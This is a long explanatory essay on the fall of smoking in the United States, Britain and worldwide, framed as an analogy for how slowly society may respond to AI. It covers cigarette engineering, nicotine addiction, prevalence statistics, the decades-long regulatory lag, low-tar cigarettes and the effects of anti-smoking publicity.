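# The Decline of Smoking: Which Measures Worked, Why They Took Decades, and What This Implies for AI

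## What kind of product is the cigarette, and how far has smoking fallen?

A cigarette is a paper tube of finely cut tobacco. A smoker lights it and inhales the smoke, which carries nicotine, the addictive drug in tobacco, and thousands of other chemicals, some of which cause lung cancer and heart disease. About 42% of American adults smoked cigarettes in the mid-1960s, and about 9% did by 2025. Smoking has fallen in most other countries too.

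It took sixty years of publicity, taxes, smoke-free laws, advertising restrictions and changing manners to bring about the fall in American smoking. Together these form a counter-adaptation, the changes in knowledge, customs, law and habits by which a society reduces the harm a product does. The adaptation lag, the time between a product's wide use and an effective response, was decades for the cigarette. That lag is one reason to worry about artificial intelligence. Companies can tune AI systems to raise a measured quantity, such as time spent or sales, and can change those systems within months, so a society that reacted as slowly as it did to cigarettes would react late. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on what kind of product the cigarette is.

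### A cheap smoke that people could inhale

Before 1900 most people who used tobacco chewed it, sniffed it, or smoked it in pipes and cigars. Cigarettes remained a minor product because workers had to roll them by hand. James Bonsack patented a rolling machine in 1881, and by the end of the decade it made cigarettes 40 times as fast as a skilled hand worker, according to *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States*, a chapter of the US Surgeon General's 2000 report. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* puts the output of such machines at 120,000 cigarettes in ten hours, or 200 a minute, so a hand worker would have made about five a minute. The manufacturer James Buchanan Duke installed two Bonsack machines in 1884, and within ten years his cost per cigarette had fallen to one-sixth of its earlier level. He spent the savings on price wars, and in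 1890 merged with several rivals to form the American Tobacco Company.

Cheap production alone did not bring mass smoking. *The 500-year Cultural & Economic Trajectory of Tobacco* reports that cigarettes still made up only 2% of tobacco sales in 1900, but more than 80% by 1950. The chemistry of the smoke helped set cigarettes apart from their rivals.

In the 1830s tobacco growers in North Carolina took up flue-curing, a technique that *Inhalation Toxicology of Vaping Products and Implications for Pulmonary Health* describes. They hung the leaves on poles in a barn and warmed them slowly with heat from fireboxes outside. Leaf cured this way holds more sugar, which gives off acids when it burns and makes the smoke slightly acidic. Because nicotine is a weak base, the acidity of the smoke affects where the body absorbs it. In the alkaline smoke of a cigar or pipe, much of the nicotine is in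 a form that passes through the lining of the mouth, so smokers don't need to inhale, and the smoke is too harsh to inhale comfortably. Little nicotine from flue-cured smoke gets through the mouth, so smokers must inhale to get the drug, and the smoke is mild enough to make this bearable. The lungs then pass nicotine into the blood much faster than the mouth does. Manufacturers strengthened these effects by adding sugar. In 1948, 26 million pounds of it went into American tobacco products, according to a trade bulletin that *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* cites.

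The cigarette gradually became an engineered product, meaning one whose makers adjust its design to increase how much people want and use it. The growers of the 1830s had no theory of addiction, and the feature that did most to make their leaf addictive was, as far as anyone can tell, a by-product of making it pleasant. Later design choices were deliberate. Tobacco is about 2% nicotine by weight, and manufacturers can extract about 97% of that nicotine, so they are choosing to leave it in. A Philip Morris memorandum quoted in the Surgeon General's history described the cigarette as a "package" for a "product", nicotine. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the major companies had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, by methods that included adjusting the tobacco blend, paper and filter and adding ammonia.

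Mild smoke also made it easier to start young. A boy's first smoke had usually been a cigar, which tended to make him sick. In 1907 a Wisconsin court used this to justify treating cigarettes differently in law. The judges wrote that before cigarettes, "agonies of nausea" had usually put off the habit until a person was reasonably mature. The cigarette also fitted into short breaks at work, needed no skill or equipment beyond a match, and cost little to throw away half-finished. In 1925 the *New York Times* called it "short, snappy, easily attempted, easily completed".

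### Selling it

Once machines could make enough cigarettes to meet demand, the American Tobacco Company turned to promotion, while national advertising was still new. Cigarette companies were at first wary of advertising to women, fearing a backlash in law or public opinion. But a 1926 Chesterfield advertisement had a woman asking her companion to "Blow Some My Way", and by 1928 Lucky Strike was being marketed to dieters as a substitute for sweets. Other campaigns made medical claims, and the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) collects several of them. Old Gold promised "Not a cough in a carload". The makers of Kool, a menthol brand, offered nose and throat specialists cigarettes to hand out to patients with colds. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, took each of the major companies to court over such claims in the 1940s, but its powers were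 limited.

It is hard to say how much of the boom advertising caused. A 1940 study of the industry concluded that nobody could separate the effect of advertising from that of fashion. Incomes were also rising, and people were moving to cities, where smoking was more common. According to the Surgeon General's history, Americans used about 7 pounds of tobacco per person each year from 1915 to the late 1930s, apart from a dip in the Depression. That steady consumption is evidence against the idea that marketing created a new appetite for tobacco. Cigarette sales grew in large part by replacing cigars, pipes and chewing tobacco among men, and also by attracting women. The shift to cigarettes still mattered greatly for health because the new cigarette smokers inhaled.

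The cigarette spread despite early opposition. Temperance campaigners and health reformers attacked it from the 1880s on, and fifteen US states at one time or another banned its sale, manufacture, possession or use. Shopkeepers got round the bans by selling matches at a high price and giving the cigarettes away with them. By 1918, during the First World War, cigarettes were part of the US Army's daily ration, and even the Young Men's Christian Association, which had opposed tobacco, was sending them to the front. The last state repealed its ban in 1927. The campaigners had predicted moral ruin and a long list of illnesses, but no medical consensus supported them, and most doctors of the period thought moderate smoking harmless.

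### Nicotine in the brain

A cigarette typically contains 10 to 14 milligrams of nicotine, of which the smoker absorbs 1 to 1.5 milligrams, according to *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure*, a review of laboratory research. Published estimates of how fast nicotine reaches the brain vary. That review gives 10 to 20 seconds. *Multifactorial Etiology of Adolescent Nicotine Addiction*, a 2021 review, gives as little as 7 seconds, and *Radiosynthesis, Preclinical, and Clinical Positron Emission Tomography Studies* cites a brain-scan study in which nicotine appeared about 5 seconds after a puff.

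The older account added that each puff sent its own spike of nicotine to the brain. Researchers at Duke University tested this with PET, a scan that follows a radioactively labelled substance through the body, and found no such spikes. Brain nicotine rose steadily over the whole cigarette and took much longer to peak than the seven-second figure implied, as Medical Xpress' *New Insight on How Fast Nicotine Peaks in the Brain* (2010) reported. The first nicotine can still arrive within seconds while the level builds over minutes, but the Duke result weakens the popular explanation of addiction, in which a separate burst of nicotine rewards every puff. Cigarettes still deliver nicotine faster than smokeless tobacco, which takes about 30 minutes to produce its highest nicotine level in the blood. *Animal Models of Nicotine Exposure* attributes the lower abuse potential of smokeless products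 to this delay.

Once in the brain, nicotine attaches to receptors that normally respond to acetylcholine, one of the brain's own signalling chemicals. This makes cells in the reward pathway fire more and release dopamine, which strengthens whatever behaviour came just before. With repeated doses, many of the receptors stop responding (desensitisation). They recover when the smoker goes without, and *Smoking & autonomy*, a 2024 paper, links that recovery to craving, stress and anxiety. Another cigarette relieves these. A regular smoker may therefore be smoking in large part to relieve discomfort caused by earlier cigarettes, even though the cigarette feels calming. When nicotine repeatedly accompanies a cue, such as coffee or a work break, the pairing also causes lasting changes in the dopamine system that help to keep the person smoking.

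Most smokers start young. Nearly nine in ten American adults who have smoked daily tried their first cigarette by the age of 18. In 2014 HHS, the US health department, estimated that more than 3,200 people under 18 smoked a first cigarette every day, and that another 2,100 teenagers and young adults a day went from occasional to daily smoking. Teenagers start because cigarettes are cheap and need no practice, friends offer them, and for most of the century advertising made smoking look adult. The adolescent brain also seems to become dependent more readily than the adult brain. The serious diseases take decades to appear, so a fifteen-year-old feels the reward at once but sees no harm until long after becoming dependent.

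### How to count smokers

Smoking prevalence is the share of a population that currently smokes. Initiation means starting to smoke, and cessation means stopping for good. They fit together like water in a bath:

smokers next year = smokers now + people who start or relapse − smokers who stop − smokers who die

This equation partly explains why the decline was slow. Suppose that nobody started or relapsed after a certain date, and that an illustrative 4% of the remaining smokers quit or died each year. Halving their number would still take about 17 years. Even a measure that keeps every teenager away from cigarettes can therefore have little visible effect on adult prevalence for a decade.

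The main source of American smoking data is the National Health Interview Survey, in which interviewers visit a sample of households. It defines a current smoker as an adult who has smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their life and now smokes every day or some days. The threshold excludes people who only experimented. People who have passed it but no longer smoke are former smokers, and the quit ratio is the number of former smokers divided by the number of current and former smokers. *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults* (Agaku, 2026) reports that the 2024 survey reached 32,629 adults, with a response rate of 47.9%. The survey leaves out people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes, and it depends on honest answers.

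That response rate is a reason to doubt part of the measured fall. Far more people agreed to take part in the 1960s, and smokers may since have become especially likely to refuse, or ashamed to admit the habit. Consumption per adult is a useful check because it is calculated from cigarette sales and the number of adults, not from what people say about their smoking. According to the Surgeon General's 2014 report, it peaked at about 4,400 cigarettes a year in the early 1960s and fell to about 1,200 in 2012, a drop of 73%. Over nearly the same period, prevalence fell from about 43% to about 18%, a drop of 58%. If smokers were simply concealing their habit, prevalence would appear to fall by more than sales, but it fell by less. Untaxed cigarettes make the comparison less exact, but probably not enough to reverse it.

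Smokers today also smoke less than earlier smokers did. Dividing consumption per adult by prevalence gives a rough estimate of 28 cigarettes a day per smoker at the peak and 18 in 2012. In 2024, daily smokers told interviewers they smoked 21 packs in 30 days, or 14 cigarettes a day. People tend to understate how much they smoke, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the others, but it fits the same downward trend.

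### The American and British figures

When the first Surgeon General's report on smoking and health came out in 1964, 53% of American men and about a third of women smoked, including in hospitals, on aeroplanes and at medical conferences. Figures for all adults in those years range from 40% to 43%, depending on source and rounding. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) gives 42.4% for 1965.

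In 2024, 9.9% of adults smoked, or about 25 million people, the first time the rate had been in single digits. *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) gives a preliminary rate of 9.1% for 2025. It also reports that 6.7% of adults used e-cigarettes, some of whom no doubt smoked as well. The margin of error for the 2025 smoking rate, 8.6% to 9.7%, slightly overlaps the one for 2024, so the drop from 2024 should not carry much weight on its own. But smoking prevalence has fallen by nearly four-fifths over sixty years, far more than survey error could plausibly explain.

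Today's smokers are a different group from those of 1964, when smoking was common in every social group. In Agaku's figures for 2024, 28.7% of adults whose highest qualification was a GED (a high school equivalency certificate) smoked cigarettes, against 2.9% of those who had been to graduate school. Prevalence was 15.8% among people on low incomes and 5.6% among those on high incomes. Age may be the most informative split. Only 3.4% of 18-to-24-year-olds smoked, compared with 13.3% of people aged 45 to 64. Some of the young will still start, but a gap that wide suggests that initiation has collapsed, so prevalence should keep falling for some time as younger groups replace older ones.

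Regular, detailed federal reporting of adult smoking has stopped, and outside researchers could fill in only because the survey behind it continued. The Office on Smoking and Health, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), had coordinated the reporting. The Trump administration's cuts eliminated the office, according to a tobacco-control advocate quoted in ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026). Agaku, who works at a private research company and the University of California, San Francisco, wrote the 2024 analysis because the reporting had stopped. It appeared in the journal *NEJM Evidence* in partnership with an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. University tobacco researchers ran their own analysis of the same survey, which became CRST and CAsToR's *Ever and Current Commercial Tobacco and Nicotine Product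 Use*. A separate federal statistics centre runs the survey and still publishes some results, including the 2025 estimate and the CDC's *Cigarette and Electronic Cigarette Use Among Adults by Urbanization Level*.

The smoking rate in Britain has fallen to almost the same level. In the UK, 9.8% of adults, about 4.9 million people, smoked in 2025, down from 10.6% a year earlier and 20.2% in 2011, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Adult smoking habits in the UK*, published in October 2026. The fall was steepest among people aged 18 to 24, from 25.7% to 7.2%. A second survey by the same office, which covers people aged 16 and over and excludes Northern Ireland, gives a rate of 8.7%. Since two official figures for the same year differ by about a percentage point, small gaps between countries may not mean much.

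### Why the world has almost as many tobacco users as before

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) estimates that 33.1% of people aged 15 and over worldwide used tobacco in 2000 and 19.5% did in 2024. These figures aren't directly comparable with the American 9.9% because they cover every kind of tobacco, including the chewed and sniffed kinds common in South Asia. Only 13.8% of the world's adults smoked cigarettes in 2024. The estimates also come from a statistical model that fits a trend line to each country's surveys, 2,034 in all, and extends it to the present. Only four surveys from 2024 were available when the WHO closed its database, so the 2024 figure is largely an extrapolation, and the evidence for the long decline is much stronger than the evidence for any single recent year.

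The number of users fell by only 13%, from 1.38 billion to 1.20 billion, while the share fell by 41%, because the world's population grew. The WHO's figures imply that the population aged 15 and over rose from about 4.3 billion in 2000 to 6.1 billion in 2024, or by a factor of 1.43. The crude share, before the WHO adjusts for differences in countries' age structures, fell from 32.3% to 19.7% over the same years, or to 0.61 of its earlier level. Multiplying 0.61 by 1.43 gives 0.87, hence the 13% drop. If the share had stayed at its 2000 level, there would have been nearly 2 billion users in 2024.

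The share of people who use tobacco is easily confused with the number of users. PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), a press release from the WHO's regional office for the Americas, describes a decline of 120 million users since 2010 as a 27% drop, but 27% is the fall in the share, and the number of users fell by about 9%.

The regional estimates show where population growth outran the falling share:

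| WHO region | Share using tobacco, 2000 | Share, 2024 | Users, 2000 (millions) | Users, 2024 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 17.9% | 9.5% | 59 | 65 |
| Americas | 29.2% | 14.0% | 172 | 115 |
| South-East Asia | 54.1% | 23.4% | 435 | 322 |
| Europe | 34.9% | 24.1% | 234 | 173 |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 27.0% | 18.0% | 74 | 98 |
| Western Pacific | 28.7% | 22.9% | 404 | 428 |
| World | 33.1% | 19.5% | 1,379 | 1,202 |

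The clearest case is Africa, where the share of adults using tobacco fell by almost half but the number of users still rose by 6 million. In the Western Pacific, which includes China, the population grew more slowly than in Africa, but the share using tobacco also fell more slowly. About 403 million of the region's 428 million users are men, nearly all of whom smoke.

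## Why did strong measures come decades after the proof of harm?

Two studies published in 1950, one American and one British, linked cigarettes to lung cancer. Americans kept smoking more almost every year until 1963, and the federal government had no power to regulate cigarettes as a product until 2009. The table divides the delay into six stages. The dates are approximate, and the fall in deaths overlaps with the slow progress towards strong laws.

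| Stage | Dates | Length | What mainly held it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use to visible disease | 1913 to late 1930s | About 25 years | Lung cancer takes decades to develop |
| Visible disease to proof | Late 1930s to 1950 | 10 to 15 years | Rival explanations, distrust of statistics, war |
| Proof to official acceptance | 1950 to 1964 | 14 years | Dispute over what proves a cause, industry denial |
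| Official acceptance to first laws | 1964 to 1971 | 2 years for pack labels, 7 for the end of broadcast advertising | Tobacco interests in Congress, a narrow view of government's role |
| First laws to strong laws | 1971 to 2009 | About 20 years for the wave of smoke-free laws and tax rises, 38 for product regulation | Low-tar cigarettes, the argument from free choice, industry influence |
| Fewer smokers to fewer deaths | 1963 to 1990 (white men) | 27 years | Disease from earlier smoking |

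Nearly 40 years passed between the first national cigarette brands and good proof that smoking killed people. Most of the strong laws came at least 40 years after that proof, so ignorance accounts for less than half of the adaptation lag.

### Before the proof

Doctors had reported only 140 cases of lung cancer by 1898 and 374 by 1912, according to *Chemoprevention of Lung Cancer*. Cigarettes were also still uncommon. R. J. Reynolds launched Camel, the first modern blended brand, with a national campaign in 1913. Annual consumption per American adult rose from 54 cigarettes in 1900 to 1,485 in 1930 and 3,522 in 1950, according to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024).

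Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking. In Korea, the time from starting to smoke to diagnosis was about 43 years for men and 34 for women, according to *Latency period of lung cancer in relation to tobacco smoking in Korea*. Some smokers fall ill much sooner, though, and lung cancer had been so rare that these early cases were enough to raise the national rate, which in Korea lagged behind smoking by only about 15 years. When cigarettes first became a mass product, the delay was about 25 years, according to *This is not a pipe*.

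Isaac Adler, a physician, suggested a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1912. But when lung cancer deaths began to climb, many doctors thought they were simply getting better at diagnosing the disease, and others blamed road tar, car exhaust or factory smoke. In Britain, cases among men over 45 rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945. Ernest Kennaway, who studied death certificates there, pointed to cigarettes, but *Medicine and the Public* reports that his work carried little weight because it rested on statistical correlations. Two German studies from 1939 and 1943 used a better method and also implicated smoking. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-speaking scientists rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war.

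The better method was the case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. In 1950 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published a study of 684 lung cancer patients in the United States, and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published one in Britain. Both found a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. Case-control studies can mislead if sick people remember their habits differently or if the comparison group is badly chosen, so several teams began cohort studies, which record people's habits first and then track who dies. The American Cancer Society followed about 180,000 older men. By June 1954 the heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers. Studies of British doctors and American veterans gave similar results. Wynder's team had also produced tumours in mice by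 painting tobacco tar on their skin. *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* dates scientific acceptance of the link to 1954.

### What counted as proof

Acceptance was far from complete. Some critics insisted on a detailed biological mechanism or a randomised trial, although no researcher could make some people smoke for decades and keep others from smoking. Others wanted a unique link between cause and disease, like those bacteriologists had found between germs and infections. Smoking could not meet that standard, since most smokers never get lung cancer and some non-smokers do.

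The size of the association answered the common objection that smoking was harmless and that some inherited trait made people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. For that to be true, if smokers had nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, even if it caused every case. Nobody had found such a trait. A 1959 review by leading public health scientists concluded that the same evidence would count as "beyond dispute" if it were about a new substance that hundreds of millions of people were not already addicted to and a large industry did not depend on.

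That industry had been organising since December 1953, when the heads of the main tobacco companies met and agreed on a common strategy with the help of the firm Hill & Knowlton. They published a "Frank Statement" nationwide, pledging their commitment to public health, and founded a research committee run by the scientist Clarence Cook Little. Little insisted that statistics alone could not prove a cause, and the companies paid for research meant to draw attention away from cigarettes. In a 1966 government survey, more than 60% of smokers also believed that the link with cancer was unproven because it rested on statistics alone, according to the Surgeon General's 2014 report.

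It is hard to say how many years this campaign delayed strong measures. Britain's Royal College of Physicians did not publish its report naming smoking as a cause of lung cancer until 1962, only two years before the American report. Medical caution would probably have caused some years of delay even without the campaign. The campaign may have mattered more after 1964, when the science was largely settled but politicians could still cite a controversy.

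### The 1964 report

Surgeon General Leroy Burney had already stated in 1957 that the evidence pointed to smoking as a cause of lung cancer. But he published his statements in medical journals and sent them to state health officers, and few members of the public noticed. In June 1961 four private health organisations, including the American Cancer Society, asked President John F. Kennedy for a national commission. In their letter, they sought a solution that would interfere least with "the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals", according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. The administration acted a year later, after the British report had attracted wide attention.

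The new Surgeon General, Luther Terry, drew up a list of about 150 scientists and let the medical associations, several government agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby, strike off any name for any reason. Terry also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. This produced a committee of ten whom the companies could not easily call biased. The neutrality rule also covered staff, and the executive director had to resign after telling a journalist that the evidence suggested smoking was dangerous. LeMaistre and colleagues recount that in May 1963 the committee learned that its timetable had been abruptly shortened, and its members threatened to resign together at a press conference and kept control of the work.

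The committee did no experiments of its own. From November 1962 it worked through over 7,000 published papers, and more than 150 outside experts advised it. It judged each association by five criteria: whether different studies agreed (consistency), how much the risk rose with exposure (strength), how closely the exposure went with that particular disease (specificity), whether the exposure came before the disease, and whether the association fit what scientists knew from other sources, such as animal experiments. No single criterion was decisive, and the committee said openly that the final step was a judgement. This method let officials act on observational evidence without waiting for a trial that was impossible to run.

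On 11 January 1964 the committee concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, and that the more limited data for women suggested the same. Average smokers had nine to ten times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at least twenty times. Smokers' overall death rate was 70% higher than non-smokers'. The committee also named smoking as the most important cause of chronic bronchitis. It was more cautious about nicotine, calling smoking a "habituation" and not an addiction, partly because giving up tobacco, unlike some drugs, never threatened the user's life. Until another Surgeon General reversed that judgement in 1988, the companies could say that smokers were making a free choice.

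Terry released the report on a Saturday to protect the stock market and to catch the Sunday papers. Officials banned smoking at the press conference, and some reporters went out to the corridors to smoke, according to a *New York Times* headline reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

### Why the first laws were weak

The committee called for "appropriate remedial action" but did not say what that action should be. Terry had planned a second phase to recommend measures, but it never fully took place. The health secretary, Anthony Celebrezze, had said in 1962 that telling citizens to stop smoking was not the federal government's job. Most officials thought their job was to give consumers accurate information, and they rejected proposals to put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which they considered impractical.

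In June 1964 the Federal Trade Commission announced that cigarette packs would have to carry health warnings from January 1965, and advertisements from July 1965. Congress replaced this plan with a weaker law, which took effect in January 1966. The law required packs to state that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", a much less certain claim than the committee's. It also prohibited requiring any other health statement on packs, and stopped the Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements until July 1969. Reporters at the time thought the industry had accepted a label in exchange for protection from regulators, and historians later found the industry had used its connections in government to keep the label weak.

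Tobacco-growing states had influence well beyond their own votes. The American Medical Association opposed warning labels in 1964 and published a brochure that described experts as divided. Historians attribute its position partly to its need for southern allies in Congress against Medicare, the planned public health insurance for older people. The Tobacco Institute circulated a pamphlet about the industry's importance to the economy and to federal revenue. The evidence that tax revenue itself delayed action is weaker, and that revenue later gave states a reason to raise tobacco taxes.

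Many of the people who would have to support stronger laws also smoked. In 1964, up to 60–70% of young and middle-aged men did, according to the U.S. Surgeon General (2014), as did almost half of young women. Members of Congress were nearly all men, so many of them presumably smoked too. Addiction also affected how people read the evidence. In a 1956 study, better-educated non-smokers were more likely than other non-smokers to accept that science had proved a link between smoking and ill health, while better-educated smokers were more sceptical than other smokers.

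Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971, a date chosen so that broadcasters could still show the advertisements during the New Year's Day football games. The ban also ended the free airtime that anti-smoking messages had received since 1967 under a rule requiring broadcasters to present both sides of a controversy. Tobacco companies moved much of their spending to print, and their magazine advertising rose from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. Major magazines in one sample cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65% in the years after the ban.

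### Low-tar cigarettes

The companies also changed the cigarette. They began adding filters widely in the 1950s, and over the next fifty years the machine-measured tar in American cigarettes fell by more than 60%. Tar is the sticky residue of smoke, and it contains many of the chemicals that cause cancer. But the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) concluded that these changes had not benefited public health.

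The machine drew small, slow puffs at fixed intervals and collected the smoke. Manufacturers could lower its reading by making tiny holes in the paper around the filter, so that each puff contained some fresh air. People smoke differently, because they adjust their smoking to get the nicotine they need. They take larger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, light more cigarettes, and cover the holes with their lips or fingers, often without noticing. Together these adjustments are called compensatory smoking. A rough formula shows how much they can matter:

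smoke per cigarette = number of puffs × size of each puff × (1 − share of the puff that is air from the holes)

For illustration, a machine that takes ten 35-millilitre puffs, each half air, collects 175 millilitres of smoke. A smoker who takes twelve 50-millilitre puffs and covers enough of the filter's ventilation holes to cut the air to 30% of each puff gets 420 millilitres, or 2.4 times as much. The ratio of tar to nicotine is nearly fixed, so a smoker who gets their usual dose of nicotine also gets about their usual dose of tar.

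This was deliberate. Companies had found that smokers abandoned brands that really delivered less nicotine, so they developed cigarettes that had a low machine reading but could still supply a full dose. A 1961 memo by Hugh Wakeham of Philip Morris shows that the company already expected smokers to compensate. In 1975 Philip Morris tested Marlboro and Marlboro Lights on smokers and found that both delivered the same amount of tar and nicotine. Company files also describe filters that removed particular toxins and treatments that lowered carcinogens in the smoke, but companies never developed these into a product with proven lower toxicity. To advertise a safer cigarette, they would have had to admit that their existing ones were dangerous.

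Officials contributed to this mistake. In 1966 the Public Health Service judged that less tar and nicotine probably meant less harm, and the Federal Trade Commission allowed companies to advertise tar and nicotine levels measured by smoking machines. A 1968 government pamphlet advised people who would not quit to choose a cigarette with less tar. The advice seemed reasonable because tar causes cancer, but it assumed that smokers inhaled as much tar as the machines measured.

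Studies in the late 1960s and 1970s found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands, which seemed to show that these brands were safer. Yet between two large American Cancer Society studies more than twenty years apart, the risk to smokers rose while machine-measured tar fell, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long people smoked. The National Cancer Institute offers two explanations for the conflict. People who chose low-tar brands worried more about their health and may have been more likely to quit later. Many also smoked more cigarettes after switching, and studies that compare people who smoke the same number each day leave out the harm from the extra cigarettes. These explanations are plausible but not proven. Stronger, more direct evidence comes from *Association of cigarette design features with smoker characteristics and risk beliefs*, which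 reports that cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, did not differ between tar groups in American data from 2007 to 2012.

Low-tar brands probably slowed the decline because they appealed to the smokers most inclined to stop. The Federal Trade Commission's *Rescission of FTC Guidance Concerning the Cambridge Filter Method* (2008) withdrew the 1966 permission after 42 years. By then the brands had probably already kept some smokers from quitting, and companies could easily recreate the impression of safety. Where governments banned words such as "light" and "mild", companies used "smooth" or paler packs, according to *Tobacco package health warnings about product manipulations*.

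### What broke the deadlock

As long as smoking seemed to harm only smokers, tobacco companies could defend it as a personal choice. Second-hand smoke weakened that defence. A movement for non-smokers' rights won separate seating and some local restrictions in the 1970s, when the main complaint was annoyance. The Surgeon General's 1972 report still described the health risk from other people's smoke as unknown.

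In 1981 studies from Japan and Greece found more lung cancer among people who breathed tobacco smoke at home. The industry responded to the Japanese study by arranging critical letters to the journal that published it, commissioning research to find bias in it, and attacking it in newspaper advertisements. Critics could fairly ask whether findings about heavy exposure at home applied to restaurants or offices. More studies followed, and in 1986 the Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that second-hand smoke could cause lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. The Surgeon General added that separate smoking sections in the same air space did not eliminate exposure, which was an argument for banning indoor smoking altogether.

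Almost all states already had some restrictions by then, so the new evidence did not start the trend. But between 1985 and 1988 the number of communities with laws against smoking in public almost quadrupled, to more than 300. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988, and on nearly all domestic flights two years later. During the 1990s the National Cancer Institute spent about $117 million on a programme in 17 states, where coalitions promoted smoke-free places, higher cigarette taxes and other measures. By April 2013, 24 states and the District of Columbia had laws that made all workplaces, restaurants and bars smoke-free.

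Lawsuits also damaged the companies. Smokers had sued them for decades and lost. In a case that began in 1983, lawyers for a New Jersey woman with lung cancer obtained some internal company papers, and in the 1990s an employee of a law firm that worked for the industry released many more. Between 1993 and 1998 almost every state sued to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The states could pool their money and expertise, and the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. In 1994 the heads of seven companies testified to Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive, and they were ridiculed for it.

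Four states settled separately, and the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement in 1998. The companies agreed to pay those 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, or about $8 billion a year. They also gave up billboards and branded merchandise, accepted limits on sponsorship, and had to keep placing their documents in a public archive, which came to hold tens of millions of pages. But states increasingly spent the money on other things, and only a few ever funded tobacco control at the level the CDC recommended.

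The documents also supported the federal government's own case. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken civil racketeering law, which targets organised fraud, by lying to the public about smoking. Her opinion dealt at length with low-tar cigarettes and second-hand smoke. The ruling came too late to explain the laws of the 1990s, but it may have helped the FDA gain authority over cigarettes. The agency had claimed that authority in the 1990s, and the Supreme Court had ruled that Congress never granted it. Congress did so in 2009, 45 years after federal officials had rejected the idea.

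### Why deaths fell so late

Lung cancer deaths among white American men peaked in 1990, 27 years after cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963. Among women, many of whom had taken up smoking later, the death rate was still rising when the National Cancer Institute published its review in 2001. Most of the people dying had started smoking decades earlier. A man who started at 18 in 1947 and was diagnosed 43 years later, as is typical in Korea, would have been diagnosed in 1990, at 61.

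The long wait also weakened the political case for acting early. A member of Congress who voted for a strong law in 1965 would have immediately faced angry smokers, growers and companies, but waited about 25 years to see lung cancer deaths fall. LeMaistre and colleagues estimate that smoking has killed 20 to 25 million Americans since the 1964 report.

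## Did warnings and publicity persuade people to stop?

Publicity about the dangers of smoking persuaded Americans to stop, but slowly, and people with more schooling stopped first. Each burst of publicity cut cigarette consumption by a few per cent, but consumption recovered much of that loss within a few years. The combined effect over decades looks far larger but is much harder to measure.

### How much of each fall lasted

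Three falls in American cigarette consumption coincided with health news. In 1953 and 1954 the popular press first reported widely that smoking was linked to lung cancer. The Surgeon General's report came out in January 1964, and from 1967 to 1970 television and radio stations had to carry free anti-smoking messages. The CDC's *Surveillance for Selected Tobacco-Use Behaviors*, which covers 1900 to 1994, provides the figures below, in cigarettes per adult per year.

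| Publicity | Year before | Low point | Fall | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press reports on cancer | 3,886 (1952) | 3,546 (1954) | 8.7% | Passed the 1952 level by 1958 |
| Surgeon General's report | 4,345 (1963) | 4,194 (1964) | 3.5% | Regained about three-fifths of the loss by 1966 |
| Free broadcasts | 4,287 (1966) | 3,985 (1970) | 7.0% | Regained about half of the loss by 1973, then fell again |

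The first fall in smoking was completely reversed. Many smokers had responded to the news by changing brands. Filter cigarettes, which companies advertised as removing the harmful parts of smoke, rose from 1% of the market in 1952 to 38% in 1957, according to *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report.

After 1964, consumption never returned to its 1963 peak. The report can't explain all of that, because the free broadcasts soon followed and the price of cigarettes, after inflation, rose every year until 1972. Most statistical studies of these events estimated an immediate fall of 3 to 8% in consumption, but their findings differ on whether it lasted. Researchers usually marked the years of heavy publicity in a statistical model and tested whether consumption was lower in those years than prices, incomes and other factors would predict.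 The Office on Smoking and Health's *Cigarette Smoking in the United States, 1950-1978* pointed out that this shows only that something extra lowered consumption in those years. Publicity is the obvious explanation, but the method can't confirm it.

Looking for a short dip may also understate the response to publicity, because smoking was still spreading among women in the early 1960s and even a flat trend could conceal a large response. To measure that response, researchers need to estimate how much people would have smoked without the publicity. Warner (1977), in *The effects of the anti smoking campaign on cigarette consumption*, found that major events briefly cut annual consumption by only 4 to 5%. But he estimated that Americans would have smoked 20 to 30% more in 1975 without the whole run of publicity and the policies that supported it.

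The estimate is larger than any single dip because the effects accumulate. Warner's later models included the previous year's consumption, since addicted smokers tend to carry on as before. If, for illustration, 70% of any change carried over, news that cut consumption by 100 cigarettes per adult this year would still cut it by 70 next year and 49 the year after, and new publicity would add to that. In a 1989 update, Warner estimated that consumption in 1987 would have been 79% higher without the campaign, and 89% higher without either the campaign or the price rises.

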